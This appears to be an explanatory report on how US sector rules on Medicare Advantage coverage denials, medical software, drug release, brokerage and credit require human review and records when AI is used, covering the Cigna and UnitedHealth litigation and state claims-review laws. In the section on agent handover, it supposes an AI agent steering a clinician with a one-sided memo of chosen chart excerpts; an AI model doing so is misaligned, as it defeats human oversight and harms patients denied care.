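# Human oversight and audit trails for AI in regulated decisions: what US sector rules require

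## How US sector rules reach AI

Most of the US law that governs AI in banks, brokerages, insurers and drug plants doesn't mention AI. Congress has passed no general AI statute like the one the European Union adopted in 2024. Instead, firms must follow older rules on who must take part in particular kinds of decisions and what records must be kept. A clinician must take responsibility for certain refusals of medical coverage, a lender must give reasons for turning down an applicant, and a drug maker cannot ship a batch until a designated group inside the company has approved it. A firm that uses software for part of this work still has all of these duties and must work out how to meet them.

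A *regulated decision* is a decision that a sector law governs, such as refusing credit, denying medical coverage, recommending a security or releasing a drug batch. Whether software is involved in a regulated decision depends on how it is used. A language model that drafts a bank's holiday newsletter plays no part in one, but the same model does when it ranks loan applications.

### The regulators

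Three federal agencies supervise banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks, the Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and the state banks that join its system, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation supervises the remaining insured state banks. Congress gave a separate agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the authority to write most consumer credit rules.

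The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the securities markets, but much of the daily policing of brokerage firms falls to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that nearly every firm dealing with the public must join. FINRA writes its own rules, most of which need SEC approval, and it can fine, suspend or expel those who break them.

In health care, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the federal program mainly for people over 65, and sets the terms on which private insurers may offer Medicare Advantage plans. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drug manufacture and medical devices, including some software. Other insurance is regulated largely by the states, each of which has a department that licenses insurers, reviews their conduct and hears complaints.

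### Statute, rule, guidance, examination

These bodies act through legal instruments that differ widely in force, as the law on refused loans shows. Statutes rank highest. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives a refused applicant a right to reasons, and only Congress can take that right away. Rules rank below statutes. Regulation B, the rule in this case, sets the deadline and contents of the notice. An agency writes rules under power delegated by Congress, normally after publishing a proposal and taking comments. A valid rule binds like a statute, but a court can strike down a rule that goes further than the statute allows. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, which makes ambitious new rules riskier to write.

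*Supervisory guidance*, a regulator's statement of good practice, ranks lower. Regulators cannot enforce it on its own, a limit the bank agencies wrote into their regulations in 2021. An agency can also withdraw guidance without asking for comment, so guidance can change much faster than a rule. SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's 2026 letter on how banks should manage their models, is guidance, and so is a bulletin from a state insurance commissioner. A model law from the commissioners' national association binds nobody until a state adopts it.

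In an examination, the regulator's staff read a firm's files, question its managers and test whether its controls work. An examination creates no new duty, but it can have consequences. Bank examiners can lower a bank's rating, which can raise its deposit insurance premiums or delay a merger. If they find a violation of law or an unsafe practice, the agency can issue an order or impose a fine. Much of the practical effect of guidance comes from these examinations. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) is a framework, dated November 4, to help examiners evaluate banks' ordinary use of AI. A bank that departs from such a document does not break the law by doing so, but it will have to explain itself to examiners who are using the document.

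### Why old duties cover new tools

US sector rules reach AI mainly through their wording. Credit law places its duty on a "creditor" who takes "adverse action", meaning a refusal or worsening of terms that gives the applicant a right to notice and reasons. That wording applies whether a loan officer, a scorecard or a neural network produced the refusal, and a firm could claim an exemption for software only if the text contained one. Regulators have read the law the same way, signaling that they will judge AI decisions as financial actions and not as technology outputs, according to PYMNTS's *Proposed National AI Framework Would Test Banks' AI Decision Models*. Goodwin's *The Evolving Landscape of AI Regulation in Financial Services* (2025) reports that several states have clarified that they will assess discriminatory AI under their existing laws against unfair or deceptive practices.

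Software also cannot hold a license, pay a fine or lose its job. American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so the program's acts count as the user's.

Determining how a firm can satisfy these duties is harder than determining whether they apply, because many of the rules were written when a person made the decision and could explain it afterward. Some rules require a human, such as a clinician for a coverage denial, and software cannot substitute for that person, however good it is. Others require a result, such as accurate reasons or a complete file, and let the firm choose how to produce it. Under these rules, a firm can automate a great deal, provided it can still produce the result when an examiner or a court asks for it.

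A regulated firm remains responsible when it buys an AI system from a vendor. A bank that licenses a credit model is still the creditor. In their 2023 guidance on third parties, the bank agencies took the position that a bank owes the same legal duties for an outsourced activity as for work by its own staff. Medicare's regulations leave ultimate responsibility with the plan when a contractor reviews claims. Federal drug rules make the *quality unit* (the group in a drug manufacturer that must approve or reject materials, procedures and batches) responsible for products that a contract manufacturer made. A contract can require the vendor to pay for a failure, and the vendor may have its own liability, but neither relieves the firm of responsibility. Because the firm may have to answer for a system whose inner workings the vendor would prefer to keep secret, it has good reason to negotiate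 access to logs and test results before signing.

### Agents, loops and trails

An *AI agent* is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps, using software tools, with little or no human approval between steps. For example, when a customer writes to an online shop about a broken kettle, an agent reads the message, finds the order, checks the return window, issues the refund and emails a shipping label. No employee looks at any of this until the weekly totals come in. A chatbot that only explains how to request a refund is not an agent.

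With a *human in the loop*, a person reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect. For example, an email program might draft a reply and wait for its owner to press "send". With a *human on the loop*, a person monitors a running system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. A supermarket self-checkout attendant, for instance, approves very little in advance but watches the machines and can freeze any of them. If the attendant needs an absent manager's key to do so, or has forty machines to watch, the arrangement no longer meets the definition, even if the store's procedures say it does.

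An *audit trail* is a time-stamped record from which someone else can reconstruct what happened, who or what did it, and on what basis. In a hospital medication chart, for example, each entry shows the dose, the time, the nurse who gave it and the doctor's order for it, so the next shift can follow the treatment. Even a long server log is not an audit trail if only its engineer can interpret it.

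Sector rules name a role or an action and seldom use terms such as "human in the loop" or "human on the loop." Readers have to work out from the text whether a person must approve each decision beforehand or may supervise many at once. The difference can be decisive for an AI agent, because requiring approval at every step removes most of the reason for using one.

### Executive Order 14434 and "super intelligence"

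Federal documents from the fall of 2026 onward often call AI "super intelligence", or SI. President Trump signed the White House order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) on September 29, 2026. It is order number 14434, according to *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026). Agencies must now use the new term in their letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

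The legal effect is slight. According to Stanciuc, the order defines SI as whatever US law already defines as AI, exempts old rules, contracts and grants, and otherwise applies only as far as the law allows. The existing definition, in Title 15 of the US Code, covers roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives set by people. That includes both simple credit-scoring models and agents. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until November 28, to draft a new definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the statutory one, which would require an act of Congress.

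The new name is easy to misread. Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Some agencies still write "AI". Despite its title, the OCC's framework concerns the systems that banks already use in normal business.

### Federal power, state power and the attempt to displace state AI laws

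Federal law overrides, or *preempts*, state law when Congress so provides in a statute, or when a state law conflicts with a federal statute or a valid federal rule. Congress has drawn the line differently in each sector:

- **Insurance.** The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 leaves the field mainly to the states. Employer health plans that pay claims from their own funds are largely outside state insurance law.
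- **Medicare Advantage.** Federal standards displace state ones, except on licensing and solvency.
- **Brokerage.** States may pursue fraud, but a 1996 statute bars them from adding their own record-keeping requirements for brokerage firms.
- **Credit.** The Equal Credit Opportunity Act works as a floor, and states may protect applicants further.

As a result, a state law on AI in claims review can apply to an insurer's commercial plan but not to its Medicare Advantage plan, even if the same software reviews claims for both.

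Since 2025, the Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried to block state laws that specifically target AI. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in May 2025, but the Senate removed it that July by a vote of 99 to 1. Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also threatened states that have "onerous" AI laws with the loss of certain federal broadband money. Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on January 9, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026).

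Colorado became the test case when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the state's 2024 AI Act, which dealt with algorithmic discrimination. In April 2026 the Justice Department sided with xAI, as Axios reported in *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The state agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court had ruled on a preliminary injunction, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The court had not ruled when Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement built around notices on May 14, a sequence set out in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The administration therefore got a weaker Colorado law but no precedent to use against other states.

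On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices, sought comment on a proposed policy statement. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that, under the proposal, a company that alters its AI's outputs to comply with a state law may be deceiving consumers. The federal ban would override a state law requiring such changes to the extent that the two conflict. Sequeira (2026) notes in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the Colorado law singled out in the proposal no longer existed by then. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law.

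The FTC's theory has some legal basis, since a state cannot require what a federal statute forbids. But a policy statement is only guidance, and the FTC or a company would still have to persuade a court that the conflict is real. The theory is also harder to apply to insurers, because the McCarran-Ferguson Act applies the FTC Act to the insurance business only where state law does not already regulate it.

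As of early December 2026, the federal effort to override state AI laws rests on an executive order, a legislative framework the White House sent to Congress in March, and the FTC's proposal. None of these is a statute, and state AI laws remain in force unless a state repeals them or a court blocks them. States have kept legislating, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), a Senate draft in September would have overridden state AI laws.

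The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would bar new state obligations on AI *developers* in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, but leave in place generally applicable law and rules for those who deploy or use AI. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, proposed in November that state laws more protective than the bill should also survive, and Democrats take over the House in January. Banks, insurers and brokers mostly deploy AI that others develop, so the bill would not affect most of their state-law duties. How courts interpret "developer" would matter more to a bank that builds its own models.

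### The duties by sector

The table gives the main duties in outline. Those on bank and insurer models rest largely on guidance.

| Sector | Regulated decision | Human who must be involved | Main record duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | Denying coverage as not medically necessary | Physician or other qualified health professional | Case file and written denial with reasons |
| Medical software | Acting on a recommendation about a patient | Clinician able to check its basis, if the software is to stay outside device regulation | Design and complaint files, if the software is a device |
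| Drug production | Releasing a batch | Quality unit | Batch production and control records |
| Brokerage | Recommending a security | Registered principal (a licensed person responsible for supervising others' work) | Customer communications and evidence of supervision |
| Bank and insurer models | Relying on a model in the business | Reviewers independent of the model's developers; for insurers, varies by state | Documentation of the model and its testing |
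| Consumer credit | Refusing credit or worsening its terms | No particular person; the creditor must give specific reasons | Application, information used and notice sent |
| Automated trading | Sending orders to a market | Broker's staff who control the limits; chief executive certifies them | Written description of controls and their reviews |

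## Health coverage denials that a clinician must decide

The government pays a Medicare Advantage plan a fixed monthly amount for each member. For many costly services, the plans require *prior authorization*, so a hospital or doctor must get the plan's agreement to pay before treating the patient. In 2023 the plans decided nearly 50 million such requests and denied 3.2 million, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). That volume gives insurers a reason to automate the work. Federal rules let them automate most of it, but a licensed professional must review any denial based on medical necessity before the plan issues it.

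### One request, from submission to notice

Suppose an 84-year-old woman has surgery for a broken hip, and the hospital asks her health plan to cover a stay in a skilled nursing facility. The request includes her diagnosis, the surgeon's recommendation and the therapists' notes. Software may log the request, confirm that she belongs to the plan and request missing pages from the hospital. It may also compare her record with Medicare's coverage criteria. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), she must, among other things, need skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and, as a practical matter, be able to get it only in such a facility. Since January 2026, the plan has had seven calendar days to answer a standard request and 72 hours to answer an urgent one.

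If the patient's record meets the criteria, the plan can approve the stay immediately. The Medicare Advantage regulations do not require a person to review an approval, so software can issue it.

42 CFR 422.566(d) applies when the first review leads the plan to expect a decision that is "partially or fully adverse" on medical necessity, or on an equivalent concept under another name, according to PocketLaw's *Organization determinations*. A physician or other appropriate health professional must review the decision before the plan issues it. The reviewer needs medical expertise, knowledge of Medicare's coverage criteria and a current, unrestricted US license, as FindLaw's *§ 42.422.566 Organization determinations* shows. CMS's 2024 rule for the plans required the expertise to be relevant to the service at issue, but did not require the reviewer to share the treating doctor's specialty.

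Software can draft and send the denial notice once the reviewer has confirmed the refusal, but someone must have decided on the reason by then. For example, Medicare plans affiliated with the insurer Centene must state in the letter which specific criterion led to the denial.

Suppose the plan approves the stay, and two weeks later its software predicts that she will be ready to go home on day 17. Ending coverage while she still wants care is a new decision, and a clinician must review it if the reason is that she no longer needs the facility. The regulation therefore requires a human in the loop for such denials, but lets the plan approve care with a human on the loop or with no human involved.

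### The individual patient and the data set

A second regulation, 42 CFR 422.101(c), requires the plan to apply Medicare's coverage criteria and consider the member's medical history, physician recommendations and clinical notes. Centene's policy repeats those three items almost word for word. If a doctor signs a denial after seeing only a predicted discharge date, the denial meets the review requirement of 422.566(d) in form, but the plan has still violated 422.101(c).

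CMS applied these provisions to software in a set of questions and answers dated February 6, 2024. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the document explains a rule that has governed coverage since the start of 2024. As guidance, it adds no duties of its own. According to the answer quoted by the Heart Rhythm Society (2024), an algorithm may assist with coverage decisions, but the plan must ensure that it complies with every rule on how plans make them. AAMC's *CMS Addresses Use of AI by Medicare Advantage Plans* reports that a tool does not comply if it bases decisions on a larger data set instead of the patient's own history, doctor's recommendations or notes.

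CMS also considered a case similar to the hip fracture. A plan may use software to predict how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility, but it cannot end coverage on that prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient and find that she no longer meets the coverage criteria. A plan also may not let an algorithm change its coverage criteria over time, because it must publish any criteria of its own. Manatt's *CMS Weighs in on the Use of Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence* concludes that plans can use AI to facilitate coverage decisions but "cannot fully delegate the process".

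When CMS wrote these answers, it had in mind statistical predictors that compare a patient with thousands of others on a few characteristics. A current language model can read the whole chart, including the surgeon's letter, and apply the published criteria to it, so the objection about data sets is much weaker against such a model. The clinician requirement in 422.566(d) still applies, because it depends on the outcome of the decision, not on how good the software is.

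### Why software may approve but not deny

If software wrongly approves the woman's stay, the plan pays for care she did not need. If it wrongly denies the stay, she may go home unable to reach the bathroom, and she or her family must appeal while she is ill. According to Potter, only about 12% of 2023 denials were appealed. The plan's income per member is fixed, so within limits it keeps what it does not spend on care. It therefore already has good reason to catch wrongful approvals, but much less reason to catch wrongful denials.

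Because a treating doctor has already examined the patient and recommended the care, an automatic approval rests on at least one clinician's judgment. An automatic denial would overrule that doctor without any other clinician reviewing the case.

Unnecessary care also does harm. A needless operation exposes the patient to infection, and taxpayers and other members share the cost. This is a fair reason to check some approvals, particularly of risky procedures, but not a reason to remove the check on denials.

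A more serious objection is that a mandatory human step might add errors if software came to judge medical necessity better than a hurried doctor. But when clinicians see only the cases the software would refuse, they can only confirm a refusal or change it to an approval. Their review can therefore add wrongful approvals, which mostly cost money, but not wrongful denials, unless the plan sets its software to refuse more readily because a doctor will look at the case later.

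The workload also seems manageable. If a physician spent 15 minutes on each of the 3.2 million denials of 2023, the total would be 800,000 hours, or a year's work for about 400 full-time reviewers across the entire Medicare Advantage industry. The real figure would be higher, since reviewers also see cases they end up approving.

Software chooses which cases the reviewer sees, and this is the weak point in the arrangement. A reviewer who sees only requests the software has flagged as doubtful may come to expect that most should be denied, and people tend to accept a machine's suggestion. How well the patient is protected depends on how carefully the reviewer examines the file.

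### What counts as review

The regulation does not define "reviewed", though it is fairly specific about the expertise a reviewer needs. Section 422.101(c) implies that the reviewer must have access to the record, because weighing clinical notes requires seeing them. A software summary may help the reviewer find the relevant page, but if the reviewer cannot open the notes behind it, the software's developer has in effect chosen the evidence. Neither regulation sets a minimum review time or expressly protects a reviewer who disagrees with the software.

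The litigation over Cigna's PxDx system concerns how much time doctors spent reviewing claims before denying them. PxDx compared the procedure on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If the two did not match, it sent the claim to a company doctor, who could sign off on denials in batches. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

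Cigna replied that PxDx was simple sorting technology and did not use AI. It applied the system to low-cost tests and procedures that patients had already received, so a denial affected payment and did not stop treatment. This defense has some merit, because if a plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, reading the chart may change nothing. But a reviewing doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim cannot find a second diagnosis that is in the chart but missing from the claim.

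Members sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. Much of the argument concerned plan documents that promised medical necessity decisions by a medical director; the Medicare Advantage regulations were not at issue. In March 2025 the court let part of the case proceed, finding it plausible that Cigna had abused its discretion by treating batch sign-off as a medical director's decision. The case was still pending in September 2026, according to Potter. It shows that a rule aimed only at AI would miss some of the practices that worry patients most, since a lookup table and a doctor clicking "approve all" can produce the same result without AI.

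### The nH Predict litigation

Freedom to disagree is central to *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a proposed class action filed in federal court in Minnesota in late 2023. Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter, a former Cigna executive and now a critic of the industry, writes that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and that the family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits the fractures, the appeals on his behalf and its refusal to cover his care after the denial. It denies the complaint's account of how it decides claims.

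The dispute concerns nH Predict, a tool owned by naviHealth, a manager of post-hospital care that UnitedHealth acquired in 2020. It compares a patient with similar past patients in a database of about six million to estimate how much care the patient will need. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth treated this estimate as the decision. In Asp and Grant's *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a joint scheduling filing by lawyers for both sides, the plaintiffs say UnitedHealth made its nurses and physicians "adhere precisely" to the tool's output and left them no room to judge a claim on its merits. Potter cites internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, with staff who missed it at risk of discipline. The "90% error rate" often attributed to the tool is the alleged share of *appealed* denials that were reversed,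 not the error rate for all denials.

UnitedHealth answers that physicians made every adverse decision. According to its February 2026 memorandum, naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, who may approve care but not deny it. A coordinator who cannot establish medical necessity refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors. The directors are all physicians, get eight to twelve weeks of training, and review each patient's clinical information individually, according to the memorandum. It describes nH Predict as a support tool that helps members and care teams plan ahead. Humana, which faces a similar suit over the same tool, also asserts in its *Answer to Amended Complaint* (2025) that physicians decide each denial individually.

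This staffing follows the federal rule closely: many people can approve care, but only a few physicians can deny it. It doesn't resolve the plaintiffs' complaint, though, because a physician may sign every denial while the prediction determines which patients are reviewed, when, and how much pressure the physician is under to agree. The most useful evidence would be how often medical directors kept patients in care beyond the predicted date, and what happened to the directors who did so often.

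#### What the court has decided

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim ruled on which of the seven state-law claims could go forward. His *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2025) excused the plaintiffs from completing Medicare's appeals process. They had alleged that UnitedHealth made the process almost impossible to finish by issuing a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal and paying the few claims that neared the final stage.

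He then dismissed five claims as preempted by the federal standards for these plans. Since 422.101 and 422.566 already govern how plans make coverage decisions, a state-law finding that UnitedHealth had used nH Predict unreasonably would regulate the same subject. The two contract claims survived because they require the court only to compare UnitedHealth's conduct with its own documents, in which it told members that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" made the decisions.

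The case may therefore never establish what "review" means in 422.566(d). A plan whose documents made no promise about physicians would not face this contract claim, though CMS could still enforce the federal duty through audits and penalties. The promise is looser than the regulation in one respect, because "clinical services staff" need not be physicians.

The contract theory has nevertheless given the plaintiffs access to many internal records. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), which Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins issued on March 9, requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also produce records on how it evaluates, pays and disciplines coordinators and medical directors, along with the files of its internal AI Review Board. It does not have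 to produce the source code, data or underlying medical guidelines. Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* adds that the company must identify the reviewers involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class.

Elkins allowed requests going back to 2017 so that the plaintiffs could compare practices before and after UnitedHealth began using the tool. She cited an October 2024 Senate staff report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase fits the plaintiffs' theory, but stricter human reviewers at a new contractor could also explain it. The records on pay and discipline should help distinguish between these explanations.

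The parties also disagree about the damages for any breach. One measure proposed in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) is the extra premium that members paid for human review they allegedly did not get. On that measure, members would not have to prove that any particular denial was medically wrong. UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which generally bars damages claims that challenge a price filed with a regulator. Elkins allowed it to add the defense on September 1, 2026, and extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert disclosures to October 14, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026).

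As of September 2026, the court had not certified a class or ruled on whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) had set December 31, 2026 for the class certification motion and about December 6, 2027 for trial readiness. In September, Elkins asked the parties to propose further extensions.

### State laws on software in claims review

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, goes further than the federal regulations in regulating the software itself. A health plan's tool must base its output on the patient's own history and circumstances, and may not rely solely on a group data set. The state must be able to inspect the tool, and the plan must review its performance periodically. The tool may not "deny, delay, or modify" care for reasons of medical necessity. Only a physician or other licensed professional competent in the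 specific clinical issues may decide medical necessity, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history.

The word "delay" extends the ban beyond denials to software that holds up treatment without refusing it, for example by repeatedly asking a hospital for more documents.

Other states passed laws in 2025 that resemble California's but differ in wording that could decide a case:

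- **Texas (SB 815)** bars a reviewer from using an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly", and lets the insurance commissioner audit such systems at any time.
- **Nebraska (LB 77)**, in force since January 2026, bars an AI-based algorithm from being the *sole* basis for denying, delaying or modifying care on medical necessity. Companies must disclose their use of such algorithms.
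- **Arizona (HB 2175)**, in force since mid-2026, requires a medical director to review each medical necessity denial individually, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source.

If a program recommends refusal and a doctor agrees after reading the file for two minutes, the denial is probably lawful in Nebraska, because the algorithm was not the only basis. In Texas, a patient could argue that the program "partly" made the decision, although an insurer would reply that the doctor made all of it and the program only advised. Arizona's law has the most useful test, which is whether the doctor exercised judgment. That test applies equally to a Cigna-style lookup table, a nurse's recommendation and a language model. Because the law does not depend on the use of AI, it is a poor target for the federal campaign against state AI laws.

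None of these state laws is likely to reach Medicare Advantage. The Minnesota ruling did not concern SB 1120, but its reasoning would apply to a state law on how plans decide medical necessity. An earlier appellate decision allows states to fill in details where the federal standard is very general and states have traditionally regulated the subject. Tunheim found that coverage decisions met neither condition on the arguments before him. A state could still argue that its AI rules add detail the federal regulations lack, but it would also have to show that states have traditionally regulated the subject. For now, the state laws mainly protect people in commercial plans that states regulate.

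### CMS's later rules and the WISeR pilot

In late 2024, CMS proposed requiring Medicare Advantage plans that use AI or other automated systems to preserve equitable access to services, whether a person or a machine made the decision. The final rule for 2026, issued in April 2025, left the proposal out, and CMS said only that it would consider whether future rulemaking was appropriate. The rule did clarify that a coverage decision made while a patient is receiving care, such as a decision to cut short a nursing stay, is a formal determination that carries notice and appeal rights.

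The proposal for 2027, published in November 2025, contained no replacement for the AI safeguards, and an agency normally cannot finalize a requirement it never proposed. CMS instead proposed to stop requiring plans to analyze each year how prior authorization affects disadvantaged members. The clinician requirement and the 2024 answers therefore remain the main federal limits on AI in these decisions.

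CMS has brought AI-assisted review into traditional Medicare, where the government pays claims directly and has seldom required prior authorization. Its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and CMS plans to run it for six years. Technology companies review requests for selected services that CMS considers prone to overuse, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and arthroscopic surgery for knee arthritis. A provider who does not seek approval in advance faces a review before Medicare pays.

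The companies may use AI to screen requests, but a licensed clinician must make any decision that a service does not meet Medicare's criteria. Regulation 422.566 does not apply to traditional Medicare, so this requirement comes from the model's terms. Providers may resubmit a refused request as often as they like.

CMS pays the companies a share of the savings from care that their reviews avert, adjusted for quality. This creates the same incentive to deny care that makes denials risky in Medicare Advantage, but more directly, because a company's income depends on what its reviewers turn down. A clinician on the company's payroll protects patients only if the company does not reward denials. CMS can check for such rewards by auditing denials and comparing how often each company's clinicians reject the software's suggestions.

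### What an agent may do alone

Under the federal regulations, an AI agent can handle the hip-fracture request from arrival to approval without human help. It can retrieve the chart, ask the hospital for information, apply the criteria, issue the approval and schedule the next review. A plan should limit this authority carefully because its approvals are binding. Since 2024, a plan that approves a service in advance may not later refuse payment for lack of medical necessity, and may reopen the decision only for good cause or on evidence of fraud.

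An AI agent must hand the case to a qualified clinician instead of refusing coverage itself. A partial denial based on medical necessity, such as approving 10 of the 20 days a hospital requested, requires the same handover. The plan can't avoid the rule by waiting, because a missed deadline counts as a denial that the patient can appeal.

Because 422.566(d) covers only denials based on medical necessity, an AI agent may issue some other denials on its own, such as rejecting a request for someone who left the plan last year. It is less clear whether the rule applies when a plan labels a denial "benefit limit" or "insufficient documentation" but someone had to judge the patient's condition to make that decision. A cautious plan would send those cases to a clinician too.

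The handover from the agent to the clinician needs the most attention. An agent that has built a case for refusal can give the clinician a persuasive memo with well-chosen excerpts from the chart. To keep the review from becoming a formality, a plan can require the agent to also present the evidence for approval, link each statement to the original note, and leave the decision field blank for the clinician to fill in. The regulations don't require any of these measures, but without them a plan would find it harder to show that its clinician did more than sign.

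## Medical software and drug production: when a professional must be able to check the machine

Medicare's rules require a clinician to review a denial suggested by an insurer's software before it is issued, but they do not require the software to show the clinician how it reached that suggestion. Medical device law gives software makers a reason to show it, because they may be able to sell a program without going through the FDA if doctors and nurses can check its advice for themselves.

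Software that helps diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device. Before selling a new device that carries more than slight risk, a company generally needs the FDA's authorization. Most companies seek it through a *510(k)* filing, in which they argue that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Afterward they must run a quality system and report serious injuries. In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from these rules by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

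### The four criteria

Software escapes device regulation under this section only if its maker intends it to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory test instruments, or patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's record, a published study or a practice guideline.
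3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. This guidance, dated January 29, 2026, made a small correction to the January 6 version, which had replaced one from 2022.

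Criterion 1 keeps AI that reads X-rays or heart tracings under regulation, however well it explains its output. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor counts as a pattern. Under Criterion 3, software remains a device if it advises patients or is meant to replace or direct a professional's judgment. An AI agent that ordered a drug by itself would therefore fail this criterion, while one that read the chart and listed three suitable drugs could meet it.

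In 2022 the FDA also treated software as a device if it gave a single answer or a risk score for a disease. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the 2022 guidance imposed conditions that were not in the statute. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers one recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program may suggest a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier prescriptions.

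A company that relies on this concession is less secure than one that meets the statute, because its product is still legally a device and the FDA could withdraw the concession. The agency made the January 6 changes without seeking public comment and could reverse them just as quickly. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call the lack of public comment unusual for revisions of this size.

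### Two ranked lists of treatments

The FDA gives two examples of programs that have almost the same design but classifies them differently. One ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient, and the other ranks authorized treatments for depression. Both take the patient's diagnosis and demographics from the medical record and base their rankings on an analysis of outcomes reported in a database of clinical studies.

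Both programs satisfy the first three criteria because they don't process images or signals, they work from medical records and studies, and they give a clinician options to consider. They differ in what the clinician can see. The cancer program gives the oncologist the full study reports, a summary of each study's strength and an explanation of how its maker selected the studies. It also identifies the studies that best match the patient, explains the ranking and shows the warnings on the drugs' labels. Because the oncologist can check the advice, the program is not a device.

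The depression program does not provide the full reports, identify the closest studies or show the warnings. A psychiatrist who doubts the top-ranked treatment has no practical way to find out why it came first, so the program fails Criterion 4 and the FDA regards it as a device.

Its maker could probably qualify for the exemption by adding a few screens, which is far cheaper than filing a 510(k). This incentive helps patients, but only up to a point. The statute concerns what the software enables, so the maker need not prove that busy clinicians open the reports. The FDA says only that some developers may need to test whether users can follow the explanation. The government can still bring exempt software under regulation, after notice and comment, if it finds that the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

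### Opaque models

The FDA names AI techniques among the methods that a software maker may describe, and it recommends the same plain-language account for proprietary software as for any other, so neither complexity nor secrecy alone rules out a model. The account should list the inputs, summarize the method, and describe the data behind it and the software's performance in validation studies. The output should also warn the clinician when the patient's record is missing expected data.

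Another of the FDA's failing examples shows where an opaque model runs into trouble. The program reads a patient's record, including the radiologist's report on her latest mammogram, and lists options for follow-up. Its maker trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and tells clinicians how well it detects cancer overall. The FDA finds three faults:

- The clinician cannot tell which facts from the record or the report the program used.
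- The maker gives no details of how the cases varied by site, breast density or ethnicity, or of whether it tested the program on separate data. The clinician therefore cannot judge whether the results apply to this patient.
- The program does not show which variables most influenced its recommendation.

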